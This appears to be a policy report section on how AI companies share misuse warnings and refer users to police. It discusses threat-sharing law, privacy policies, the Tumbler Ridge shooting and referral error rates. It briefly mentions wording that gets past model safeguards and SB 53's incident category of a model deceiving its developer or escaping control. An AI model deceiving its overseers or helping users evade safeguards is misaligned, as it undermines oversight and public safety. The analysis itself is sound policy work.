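The lapses are a rough test of how much the legal protection matters. The Record wrote that the first one left federal officials unaware of the full scope of digital threats. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange this kind of information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change". The two accounts are compatible, because Daniel was describing the whole year, when short extensions kept the law in force most of the time, and his members already trusted one another. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organisations from starting to share. Most AI providers have yet to start, so they may need a stable law more than the established networks do.

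Daniel also thinks the definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but would like Congress to add terms such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model. The present wording is weakest here, because a company that distils a rival's model may have violated only the rival's terms of service, without breaking into any system. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) confirms that the Act doesn't specifically address AI, and lists wider definitions among the options for Congress.

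### What the inspectors general found

The government's main channel is Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that sends indicators from machine to machine in real time. Indicators are technical details, such as the address of a malicious website, and both government agencies and companies supply them. The following figures from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) include both indicators and defensive measures.

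| Year | Items shared | Federal participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12,041,366 | 52 | 252 |
| 2021 | 9,888,099 | 21 | 129 |
| 2022 | 809,844 | 18 | 117 |
| 2023 | 1,052,596 | 17 | 71 |
| 2024 | 10,281,582 | 18 | 87 |

One cybersecurity company that joined in March 2024 supplied most of that year's tenfold rise in shared items. Without its contributions, the total would have been at most about 2.3 million. The collapse in 2022 was also due largely to one participant, a federal one that had shared about nine million items before it stopped taking part. The number of participants fell by 65% from its peak. The service costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants.

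The number of items also doesn't measure how many attacks they stopped. The inspectors asked 135 participants for their opinion and heard from ten, all of them private organisations. Those ten found the service useful, but participants who reply are probably keener on it than the rest.

A second report, covering seven parts of the federal government, is more favourable. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) concluded that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024. It found no case in which the agencies had shared unrelated personal information, and no known harm to anyone's privacy. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) likewise found that the Act had helped the government and companies share information.

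The privacy result is encouraging, since privacy was one of the main worries in 2015. But it is a poor guide to what to expect from AI providers, because a chat can reveal much more about a person's life than a malicious web address usually does.

### What AI companies exchange and publish

The leading AI companies have agreed to share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security, unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and worrying capabilities. It is limited to risks to national security and public safety, such as advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

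If the extortionist found wording that gets past a model's safeguards, that wording would fit the agreement well because other models may have the same flaw. It is less clear that the signatories would share his email address. An ordinary fraudster, or the user in the school case, would probably fall outside the agreement. The Institute found that details of how companies use the agreement are unclear, so outsiders can't tell how often they exchange warnings. It found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares such information with other companies.

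The agreement is also only a contract. It can't protect its signatories from lawsuits or suspend a privacy statute, so they must rely on general law for anything other than a cyberattack.

Platforms nevertheless exchange warnings about people in one area, child abuse. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, runs Lantern, through which platforms send each other signals about suspected abusers. The 2015 Act wouldn't normally cover these signals, so Lantern is evidence that companies will share account details without a special statute, at least when the harm is grave and no company wants to be the one that withheld a warning.

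AI providers also publish reports to warn the public about misuse. The Institute lists eight that OpenAI published between February 2024 and October 2025. They name groups such as Storm-2035 and Spamouflage, give the number of accounts and operations OpenAI shut down, and describe the groups' methods, which include phishing, malware and election interference. Anthropic published two reports, in March and August 2025, on people who had tried to misuse Claude and how the company responded. Google's January 2025 report covered scammers and state-backed groups that had tried to misuse Gemini.

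Published reports are available to everyone, including small providers that belong to no information-sharing group, and they raise few of the legal concerns that private exchanges do. But a company can hardly publish the email addresses of people it suspects, and attackers can read the reports too. The reports are therefore more useful for showing other misuse teams what to look for than for stopping a particular person quickly. They also don't reliably show how common misuse is, because the companies choose which cases to describe.

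### Biological misuse and dangerous capabilities

The American rules cover biological misuse poorly. If a user tries to learn how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the provider can ban the user and, in an emergency, tell the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers biological weapons, but the 2015 Act covers them only if computers are also under attack. A provider with evidence that someone plans to use a weapon of mass destruction may therefore have no cyber threat indicator to send, even though federal agencies may use such indicators to prevent an attack of that kind.

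*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a clearinghouse that would avoid part of this problem by collecting reports about models rather than their users. Developers and outside researchers would report a dangerous ability to a coordinator inside the government, which would pass the important reports to agencies able to respond. In one hypothetical case, a developer finds before release that its model is good at attacking computer systems, and the government and AI developers use that ability to strengthen critical infrastructure. In another, improvements to a freely available biological design tool make it better at designing pathogens, and governments track the danger while they develop countermeasures.

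Companies don't accuse anyone in such reports, so they need to include little personal information. For the same reason, the reports can't be used to alert the police that a particular customer is trying to make a pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues also heard from many experts that existing definitions of a dangerous capability are too vague. They warn that companies may then report too much, to avoid liability for not reporting, or too little, if they fear that a report will fall outside the legal protection. They give the CyberTipline as an example of over-reporting.

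Other governments rely more on reports to the state. According to the Institute's summary of the European Union's code of practice, companies are to report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on its severity, and explain the chain of events and the model's part in it. These reports help people learn from a disaster but come too late to prevent it. Chinese rules from 2023 require providers to report users' misuse to the authorities, a much broader duty than any American one.

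### The antitrust limit

Antitrust law makes companies wary of any agreement with a competitor, including agreements between misuse teams at rival AI providers. The 2015 Act exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange indicators or help each other prevent or investigate an attack on computers. The exemption ends whenever the Act lapses, unless Congress again restores it retroactively.

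The Act also doesn't permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists, which matters for any shared list of banned users. A provider may tell its competitors how the extortionist works and which accounts he used in the attack. But an agreement among them never to serve him would look much more like a boycott, and a list of everyone a provider had banned would look somewhat like part of its customer list.

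No such exemption covers violence, child abuse or most fraud. A court would probably see little harm to competition in a warning about a would-be school shooter, but a company's lawyers have to give their advice before any court has ruled. Congress could extend both the exemption and the protection from lawsuits by adding these harms to the definition of a threat, but this would weaken the protection of privacy. The threat in a cyberattack is usually the method, which other companies can defend against without knowing who is behind it. The rule about removing unrelated personal information would remove much less in the school case, because the person is the threat.

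### Which details to pass on

Providers could start by sharing methods, which are the most useful detail and the least intrusive. A description of how the extortionist gets around a model's safeguards lets every other provider search its own records for the same behaviour. The description still works if he changes his name, and if it is wrong, no particular person is falsely accused. The 2015 Act clearly covers sharing it.

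Email addresses and other account identifiers are more personal and less durable, since anyone can open a new email account in minutes. Companies could exchange them as hashes, as they do with images, so that a recipient would recognise only addresses it already had. A recipient could still hash millions of likely addresses and look for matches, but hashes would protect people much better than a readable list.

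Payment details are harder to change, and they connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated. But criminals often pay with stolen cards, so a list of suspicious cards would include those of their victims, who might then be refused by every AI company. Family members and coworkers also share cards. A card match might justify a closer look at an account, but it seems a poor reason to close one.

Conversations are the best evidence of misuse and the most dangerous thing to share. The 2015 Act's test is necessity, and a few lines may be necessary to show what the user was trying to do. Sending the whole conversation would let a competitor's employees read what the user said about the divorce as well as the malware. In the school case, a few lines may mislead, since the rest of the chat might reveal that the user was writing a novel. That is a good reason to send violent cases to the police,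 who can get a warrant for the rest, and to tell other companies as little as possible.

### How to get off a shared list

Suppose a teacher of computer security asks a chatbot to write realistic attacks for her students. The provider mistakes her for a criminal, bans her and sends her email address to its competitors as part of a threat indicator. Under the 2015 Act, nobody has to tell her, and she can't sue over the sharing if the provider followed the rules. The government must have a procedure for informing the company if it discovers that the information wasn't a threat indicator, but the Act gives her no similar right to a correction.

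Such mistakes would be common if providers shared bans automatically. Anthropic reversed about 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026. If it had passed every ban to competitors immediately, those users might have lost access to several services because of one company's error, and a successful appeal would have restored only one. Google never restored the San Francisco father's account, even after the police cleared him, and a shared list could have spread that mistake to companies that had never seen his photographs.

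The best protection would be a rule that a listing only prompts a review. When a second provider received the teacher's address, it would look at what she had done on its own service, find lesson plans, and leave her account open. This would also reduce the antitrust risk, because each company would make its own decision. The rule would work less well against a dangerous person who has just opened an account, because there would be no history to review. In that case the second provider could watch the account more closely for a while before deciding whether to close it.

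The provider that first lists someone should also have to record why, give each entry an expiry date, and tell every recipient that the listing is withdrawn if it reverses the ban. A recipient that closed an account partly because of a listing could tell the user so and name the company that made the listing. Banks keep suspicious activity reports secret to avoid alerting launderers, but a user whose account has just been closed already knows that something is wrong. Police could ask for a delay in the few cases where disclosing the source of the warning would reveal an investigation.

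The teacher would still be appealing to the company that made the mistake. Someone independent would need to hear the remaining disputes and have the power to delete an entry for every recipient at once. This could perhaps be a clearinghouse that already held the list. The list would have to be short to keep these reviews affordable, which is another reason to leave out the millions of people who have only broken a provider's terms of service.

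## 2023 to 2025: AI providers refer users at their own discretion

An AI provider can report a user to the police without the agreement of other companies, which a shared list of banned users would require. OpenAI had reserved the right to do so within seven months of ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's *Privacy policy* (2023) allowed the company to give information about a person's use of its services to "government authorities, industry peers, or other third parties". It could do this to protect the public, to prevent illegal activity, or whenever it determined, "in our sole discretion", that someone had broken the law or its own rules. It didn't have to give the user further notice unless the law required it.

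### How the companies monitored conversations

The 2023 policy listed the prevention of crime and misuse among OpenAI's uses of personal information. It didn't explain that employees might read a chat, or what would make them contact the police.

Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect that February, said that the company detached flagged conversations from the user's ID before training its safety software on them, but could reconnect them if it needed to act against the user.

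Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that users of the Gemini chatbot can't opt out of safety review. If they turn off the setting that saves their activity, they can keep their chats out of model training, but Google still stores the chats for 72 hours and uses them to protect the public, "including with help from human reviewers". It keeps any chat that a reviewer has read for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

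These rules apply to consumers. Separate contracts cover content that business customers send, so a person who talks to a shop's chatbot may be using OpenAI's model under different terms.

### The statement of August 2025

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post about users in emotional crisis, gave a much clearer account. When OpenAI detected a user who was planning to harm others, it sent the conversation to a small team that could ban the account. If the reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company "may refer it to law enforcement". Under this wording, OpenAI could choose not to refer a case even when it met the company's own test.

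OpenAI did not refer users to the police if they threatened only to harm themselves. It trained ChatGPT to direct them to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. OpenAI said it withheld these referrals to respect privacy, "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". Privacy doesn't explain why threats against others were treated differently, since those chats are just as private. A better reason is that threats against others put a third person in danger, while sending armed police to a suicidal user may increase the danger to that user.

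The company later added other ways to respond to a risk of suicide. Adults can name a "Trusted Contact", whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be in serious danger. For users under 18, OpenAI said it would try to reach the parents and would contact the authorities if it couldn't and harm was imminent, according to *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects "imminent harm" from user*. Its rule against involving the authorities in self-harm cases therefore had an exception for minors.

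The August post angered many people, and Al-Sibai collected their objections in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Several critics expected the police to make a mental health crisis worse, and Al-Sibai noted that officers had killed a man that year while he was having a delusional episode linked to a chatbot. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried for lawyers who use AI and "often write about crimes". Others recalled that technology companies had cooperated with government surveillance before, and expected the monitoring to spread. Ari Cohn, a free-speech lawyer, argued that OpenAI's decision to report users was "the entirely predictable course correction" because people had blamed and sued the company over what unwell users did.

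Some of the objections are good, though a handful of online comments can't show what most users thought. Al-Sibai asked how OpenAI would stop "swatters", who could get police sent to someone's home by typing threats while posing as that person. A chatbot account may require only an email address, so a misuse team can easily read a genuine threat and still name the wrong person. The prediction that monitoring would spread was also partly right, since OpenAI loosened its criteria for referrals in 2026.

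The critics were also reacting to a power that OpenAI had claimed in its privacy policy for two years. Evidently few people had read the policy or understood it, which matters because American law may treat accepting such a policy as consent.

OpenAI looks for organised misuse differently. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* quotes the company as saying that it studies "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". This method suits scam networks, which repeat the same behaviour across many accounts. A person planning a shooting may reveal it in only one conversation, which would give the misuse team far less evidence.

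### How the written policies compare

OpenAI has hardly changed its disclosure clause since 2023. Its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated in June, lists the same grounds and adds that any sharing must comply with the law. Its American policy still contains the "sole discretion" ground, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Under these policies, OpenAI may report a user for any breach of its rules. In August 2025 it announced a much narrower test in a blog post, but it can change that test at any time.

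Anthropic's February 2025 policy allowed disclosure when the company determined it was necessary to protect "the health and safety of you or any other person". It also allowed Anthropic to give data to "governmental regulatory authorities" to assist their investigations, but did not explicitly mention the police. ConductAtlas shows that this wording was still in place in January 2026 and that Anthropic replaced it on July 8.

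The July version names law enforcement. Anthropic may now share data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property, to address illegal activity, or to enforce its terms. The new clause is clearer than the old one and sets a standard for the company's belief, but it also covers property damage and any kind of crime, which the old clause did not spell out. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, a summary for users, mentions only "clarity around when data may be shared with third parties" and leaves out law enforcement.

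Google's *Privacy Policy*, which also applies to Gemini, similarly lets the company share personal information when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to enforce its terms or to protect the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public. Meta's clause, as ConductAtlas quotes it, covers illegal activity, the protection of "ourselves, you, and others", and the prevention of death.

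None of these companies' privacy policies limits referrals to imminent violence. The policies leave the choice to the company, so they are a poor guide to which users it will actually refer, and a user in the school case could not learn from them what to expect. Cheon and colleagues found that, like xAI's policy, they also contain no promise to notify a referred user.

### What the Stored Communications Act permits

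A privacy policy can't authorise disclosures that a statute forbids. The Stored Communications Act restricts two kinds of business: services that let people send and receive electronic messages, and services that store or process data for the public. Pfefferkorn argues persuasively that the Act protects prompts and replies, but a chatbot fits neither category perfectly.

The second category looks like a closer fit, because a user sends text to a computer for processing. But the Act protects such data only if the provider isn't allowed to access it for any purpose beyond storage and processing. A company that trains its models on users' chats uses them for another purpose, so it could argue that this part of the Act doesn't apply to it. If a court agreed, and also held that a chatbot isn't a messaging service, the company would be freer to refer users, limited mainly by its own promises and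 other privacy laws.

If the Act does apply, a provider can read chats more easily than it can give them to the police. To hand over a conversation without a warrant, it needs one of the Act's exceptions for disclosure. De Mello Barreto explains that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, the broader law that includes the Act, lets companies monitor communications with the user's consent, in the ordinary course of business, or to protect their own rights and property.

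**Consent.** A provider may disclose a message with the consent of its sender or intended recipient. Companies usually claim consent through their privacy policies, though de Mello Barreto notes that people often question whether this is legally sufficient. If it is, OpenAI's clause would permit almost any referral, and the other exceptions would hardly matter. The surprise in August 2025 is a reason to doubt that users knew what they had accepted. A provider could also argue that it was the prompt's intended recipient and could therefore consent to disclosure. A court might well resist that argument because it would leave users with very little protection.

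**Protecting the provider.** A provider may disclose information as needed to protect its own rights or property. This would cover disclosures about someone who pays for a chatbot with stolen cards or tries to break into the provider's systems. The extortionist in the invented case attacks other companies, and their losses are not the provider's. The provider could argue that he is abusing its service, but if every breach of its rules counted as an injury to the provider, this exception would also permit almost any disclosure.

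**Emergencies.** To use the exception for danger of death or serious injury, a provider must believe in good faith that the emergency requires it to tell a government body without delay. When Congress created the exception in 2001, it required the danger to be "immediate" and the provider's belief to be reasonable, but it dropped both conditions a year later. De Mello Barreto's description is close to the older version, so it makes the exception sound stricter than it is.

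The Act's current wording requires the disclosure to be urgent, while OpenAI's test of August 2025 required the violence to be imminent. Usually a case that meets one condition meets the other, but not always. Suppose the user in the school case has bought a rifle and chosen a date three months away. The attack isn't imminent, but a provider could honestly believe that the police need to know today, before he stops using the chatbot or moves house. It could then refer him under the Act even though his case doesn't meet OpenAI's test. Companies that blame the law for their high threshold may therefore have more discretion than they admit, at least in cases of violence.

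Another exception covers evidence of a crime that a company comes across inadvertently. It is of little use to an AI provider, because a company that scans its chats for crime would have difficulty claiming that it found the evidence inadvertently.

Some serious cases still fall outside all of these exceptions unless consent covers them. One is a fraud that will empty a thousand pension accounts but injure nobody. Another is a user who talks vaguely about making a pathogen over the next few years. The harm would be enormous, but nothing seems to require a report without delay. The extortion case probably falls outside too, though it would qualify if the next target were a hospital whose patients depended on the network.

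The emergency exception also allows disclosure only to government. If a man tells a chatbot that he will kill his former wife, the provider can use the exception to send his messages to the police, but not to her.

Almost nobody outside the company can check how it uses this discretion. The Act requires the attorney general to report to Congress each year on the emergency disclosures that the Department of Justice received, and to summarise the basis for those that ended without charges. These summaries could reveal mistaken referrals, but the requirement does not cover tips that companies send to local police, as Anthropic did in the Florida case.

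### The European approach

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, so a company must justify scanning and reading a chat as well as sending it to the police. Consent is only one possible basis. OpenAI relies mainly on its legal duties and on "legitimate interests", which a company must weigh against the user's rights. OpenAI can also rely on someone's "vital interests", citing alerts about teenagers' safety as an example. Google cites legitimate interests for safety reviews of Gemini chats.

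Under the GDPR's preamble, a company may have a legitimate interest in telling the authorities about a possible crime in an individual case. A European provider could therefore report the pension fraud without an emergency, if it limited what it sent and could defend the decision. The American rule is easier to apply quickly, but it relies too heavily on urgency and on consent that users may not know they gave.

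### Requests from the police

Police can also ask providers for user data. The table shows how many requests OpenAI received, based on its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024, the corresponding report for late 2025, and its transparency page for 2026.

| Period | Account details | Conversations and files | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
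| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total grew from 71 to 794 in a year and a half, though it remains tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users. It excludes secret national security demands, which the government lets companies report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 of these for the second half of 2025.

OpenAI usually discloses some data when it receives a formal demand for conversations. It did so for 62 of the 75 requests in late 2025, which covered 84 accounts. It also disclosed data for 146 of the 224 requests for account details, a smaller share than a year earlier. It agreed to only one in ten emergency requests. The figures don't show whether this is because OpenAI is strict, because the police asked for data it didn't have, or because many of the emergencies were doubtful.

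Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), officers who claim an emergency must explain why there is no time to get a warrant and how the data would prevent the harm. The company's basic test for emergency disclosure resembles the Act's and is the same as in its *Law Enforcement User Data Request Policy* (2024). Anthropic also requires valid legal process unless immediate disclosure may prevent imminent physical harm or death. When a provider refers a user on its own initiative, nobody outside the company checks its reasoning in this way beforehand.

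OpenAI promises to notify a user before it answers a government demand, unless the law forbids this or notice would be dangerous or counterproductive. If a court order requires secrecy, OpenAI tells the user after the order expires. It makes no such promise for referrals, though it could easily notify the user once the police no longer needed secrecy. A suspect whom the police pursue with a warrant is therefore more likely to find out about the disclosure than a harmless user whom the company reported by mistake.

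Referrals may now be the more common way for OpenAI users' conversations to reach the police. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, compared with 146 government requests for content in the previous six months. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and a single referral can lead to a warrant. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's own decisions affect whose chats the police see at least as much as judges' decisions do.

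### Why the new AI incident laws mostly miss individual users

Legislators have recently begun to require reports from AI developers, but mainly about dangerous models and disasters. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The term covers four kinds of event:

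- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If the user in the school case carried out his attack and killed ten people, the provider would probably have nothing to report under the law. A terrorist who used a model's expert help to release a pathogen could well cause a reportable incident, but only after people had been harmed. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it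 within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. This faster rule doesn't cover a threatening conversation, because the conversation isn't a critical safety incident.

New York's RAISE Act, which became law that December, takes a similar approach, with a 72-hour deadline for reports. The EU's reporting rules cover more misuse. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a single death can qualify. A provider might therefore have to report a murder that its chatbot helped someone plan. The report would come after the death and go to the EU's AI Office, which supervises models and can't arrest anyone.

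These laws could still indirectly improve how providers handle misuse. A regulator that learns how a model helped a killer can ask why the safeguards failed and whether the misuse team saw the flag. But the provider decides what to do about a user who has not yet hurt anyone.

### Borrowing from banks and child protection

In March 2025, De Mello Barreto considered how a law might replace some of the providers' discretion over referrals. De Mello Barreto looked only at catastrophic misuse, mainly biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, and favoured reports to a central body that could warn other developers about a banned user.

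One model for a reporting duty is the child-protection statute, which requires providers to report what they find but doesn't require them to search for it. California considered a similar duty in SB 1047, which would have required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed it.

This pattern may discourage companies from looking for misuse. De Mello Barreto compares this with encryption at Meta, which can detect abuse images on public Facebook pages but not in WhatsApp messages, because it can't read them. An AI company could similarly move its models onto users' devices. It could also adopt homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and then truthfully report that it had seen nothing.

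Apple's record on child-abuse reports makes it plausible that a reporting duty would discourage AI providers from monitoring for misuse. But providers have their own reasons to monitor, since hackers and fraudsters cost them money and embarrass them, and most already process chats as readable text. The duty would probably discourage big providers less than smaller ones, for whom a misuse team is a heavy expense.

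The other model is the Bank Secrecy Act, under which providers would have to keep certain records of users' interactions and the government would need legal process to see them. This would stop a company from avoiding the problem by keeping no records, but chats reveal much more than cheques do. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for long-term records of a mobile phone's location, even though the phone company holds them. De Mello Barreto takes three considerations from the case: how revealing the data are, how much they cover, and whether people can avoid creating them. Chats are at least as revealing as location records, and their use is spreading fast. The third consideration is a weaker reason to require a warrant for now, because people choose what to type, but it will become stronger as AI becomes part of ordinary software.

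De Mello Barreto therefore suggests safeguards that the banking law lacks. Software would scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, and providers could not send the government unflagged chats in bulk. Providers would delete the records after a set time unless a warrant required them to be kept. Police could not use what they received to prosecute unrelated offences. An independent board would watch for any expansion of the rules, and users could sue over improper access.

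Most of these would be worth having in any referral system, including the current voluntary one. The ban on unrelated prosecutions would address a fair part of the anger at OpenAI in 2025. The scanning is more difficult because, if the law required it, defendants would argue that the provider had become a government agent. Narrow scans might survive that challenge, but no court has tested them. Because the proposal covers only catastrophes, the provider would still decide for itself how to handle the school case and nearly everyone else whom AI companies now report to the police.

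## 2026: the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the test for calling the police

In June 2025 OpenAI faced a real case much like the invented school case and did not tell the police. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada. The attack led to lawsuits by victims' families and to a debate in Canada over the legal duty to report in Bill C-34. It also made OpenAI explain publicly how it decides when to call the police.

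### The flag, the ban and the attack

OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager who had been describing gun violence. According to a letter to Canada's AI minister from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They closed the account. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that staff debated whether to contact the Canadian police. They decided not to because they had not found what O'Leary calls "credible and imminent planning".

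OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but the teenager had a second account that the system missed.

In February 2026 the Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, injured about 25, and then killed herself, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Five of the dead were schoolchildren. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. It found her second account only when her name became public, and shared it with the police too.

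Other people had already seen signs of trouble. Local police had gone to her family's home after she started a fire while on drugs. She had apparently built a game on Roblox, a platform popular with children, that simulated a mass shooting in a mall, and she had posted about guns on Reddit. As far as is known, nobody had connected these facts before the attack.

### What a referral could have changed

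A referral in June would have let the police connect the chats with the fire. Officers could have visited, talked to her family and asked whether there were guns in the house. In Canada, a judge can let police take someone's guns on safety grounds without a criminal charge. Taking guns would have helped only if the police could have found the ones she later used.

The police probably could not have arrested her for what she had typed, and they could hardly have watched her for eight months. If she had no weapon and no firm plan in June, they might well have closed the case after one visit. A referral would have given them a real chance to prevent the attack, but no one can say how good a chance.

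The public evidence also doesn't show when she planned the attack. *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), an Associated Press story reprinted by AsiaOne, reports that authorities say she plotted it with ChatGPT for months. O'Leary did not say what either account contained. If most of the planning took place on the second account, a referral in June would have given police only the early signs, and detecting that account would have mattered more than the referral threshold.

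The ban may have made her harder to follow, because OpenAI could no longer see what she wrote on the closed account and had not alerted anyone else. A provider that bans someone for violence but decides not to refer them to the police should at least look hard for that person's next account. O'Leary promised to improve detection of repeat offenders, prioritizing the most dangerous, and to check regularly how sensitive the automated flags are.

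She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, as the ministers had requested. A slow route to the police would have mattered little in this case because there were eight months to spare, but it could be fatal when an attack is a day away.

### From "planning" to "risk"

In June 2025, the test was whether reviewers could identify credible and imminent planning. OpenAI now asks whether a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The new test requires more judgement, because reviewers can point to planning in the chat but must estimate risk by predicting what the user will do next.

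OpenAI's reviewers can also now refer someone to the police who has not discussed the target, the means and the timing of an attack. This is sensible, since a person who has chosen a date has no particular reason to tell a chatbot. In the invented school case, the missing date could easily have prevented a referral under the old test, but a reviewer could now refer the user if the rest of the conversation was alarming enough.

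The test still includes the word "imminent", which is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI says about Tumbler Ridge. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June account to police if it found it today, but in June the attack was still eight months away, which is not imminent in any ordinary sense. Either reviewers now read the word loosely, or the chats were more alarming than OpenAI's short description suggests. OpenAI also made this judgement knowing about the attack, and it had an incentive to tell an angry government that it had closed the gap.

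Reading the test loosely creates legal risk for a provider, because the Stored Communications Act's emergency exception becomes harder to rely on the further away the feared attack is.

OpenAI seems to have begun the revision before the attack. O'Leary wrote in late February that it had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts on the criteria "several months ago". She did not say whether it had then rechecked old cases. Doing so would have taken little work, because the accounts that a company bans for violence and almost refers to the police must be far fewer than those its software flags. Any provider that lowers its threshold should recheck its old cases, or the change will protect people only from users whose accounts come up for review later.

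In its April post on community safety, OpenAI said that its deeper investigations of serious cases use "structured criteria" to rate the risk, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. It also said that it notifies the police when a case meets the test. In August 2025, it had said only that it "may" do so.

The post doesn't include the structured criteria. OpenAI may have good reason to keep some of them private, since a user who knew exactly which words led to a referral could avoid them. But it could publish hypothetical cases that it would and wouldn't refer to police, and users would learn much more from those than from the word "credible".

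### An illustration of how rare attackers are

A looser test should catch more attackers, but it will also send the police to more harmless people. The following example uses invented numbers to show how many harmless people would still be reported after human review. The size of the service is realistic, since ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

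Suppose that 1,000 of a service's billion users are planning an attack. Software flags 90% of the planners, or 900 people. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about a million people. Reviewers refer 80% of the flagged planners and 2% of the flagged harmless users to the police. The police receive about 720 correct referrals and 20,000 wrong ones, so about 3.5% of the referrals are correct. The other 280 planners are not referred, 100 because the software missed them and 180 because a reviewer cleared them.

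These reviewers are good at their job, since they dismiss 98% of the wrong flags, but planners are so rare that most of the users they refer are harmless. Before any flag, the odds that a given user is planning an attack are about one to a million. A planner is 900 times as likely as a harmless user to be flagged (90% against 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 900. A reviewer's decision to refer multiplies them by another 40 (80% against 2%). The odds are then 36,000 to a million, or about one to 28. To reach even odds, a referral would have to multiply them by about 1,100 instead of 40.

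The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Correct referrals | Wrong referrals | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 20,000 | 3.5% |
| Software catches every planner | 800 | 20,000 | 3.8% |
| Reviewers refer 0.2% of harmless users they see | 720 | 2,000 | 26% |
| Only 100 users are planning an attack | 72 | 20,000 | 0.4% |

Dismissing more of the wrong flags greatly improves the accuracy of the referrals, while catching more planners hardly affects it, though it may save lives. But stricter reviewers will also dismiss more real planners. If cutting wrong referrals to 2,000 meant referring only half of the planners they saw, the police would receive 450 correct referrals, and 550 planners would go unreported.

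More accurate software would avoid part of this trade-off. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless users instead of 0.1%, the police would again receive about 2,000 wrong referrals, but the reviewers would read about 100,000 cases instead of a million. A large company could afford to review even a million cases, which at five minutes each would occupy about 46 people for a year.

Whether 3.5% is too low depends on how the police respond to a referral. Many people would accept 28 quiet conversations with harmless users to find one person who is planning a massacre, but far fewer would accept 28 armed raids. A provider can therefore refer weaker cases if it tells the police how weak they are and the police act accordingly. If officers treat every referral as a confirmed threat, the provider needs a much higher threshold.

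### How well professionals predict violence

The example may overstate how accurate the reviewers would be. *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others* (Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner, 1993) compared patients at a psychiatric emergency department whom clinicians expected to be violent with an equal number of similar patients who had caused no such concern. Over the next six months, 53% of the patients expected to be violent were violent, compared with 36% of the others. The clinicians' predictions were better than chance overall, but not for female patients.

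On those figures, a clinician's concern multiplied the odds of violence by only about 1.4. If the reviewers in the example did no better, they would send the police about 540 correct referrals and 420,000 wrong ones, or roughly one correct referral in every 800.

This comparison is too harsh on reviewers, because most of their work should be easier than the clinicians'. The clinicians had to distinguish between patients who were all in crisis and often much alike, while a misuse team mostly has to separate would-be attackers from novelists, gamers and people who are angry at their boss. But after reviewers have ruled out the novelists and gamers, they are left with lonely, furious people who write about killing, most of whom will never hurt anyone. They then face the clinicians' problem with less information, because they have never met the person.

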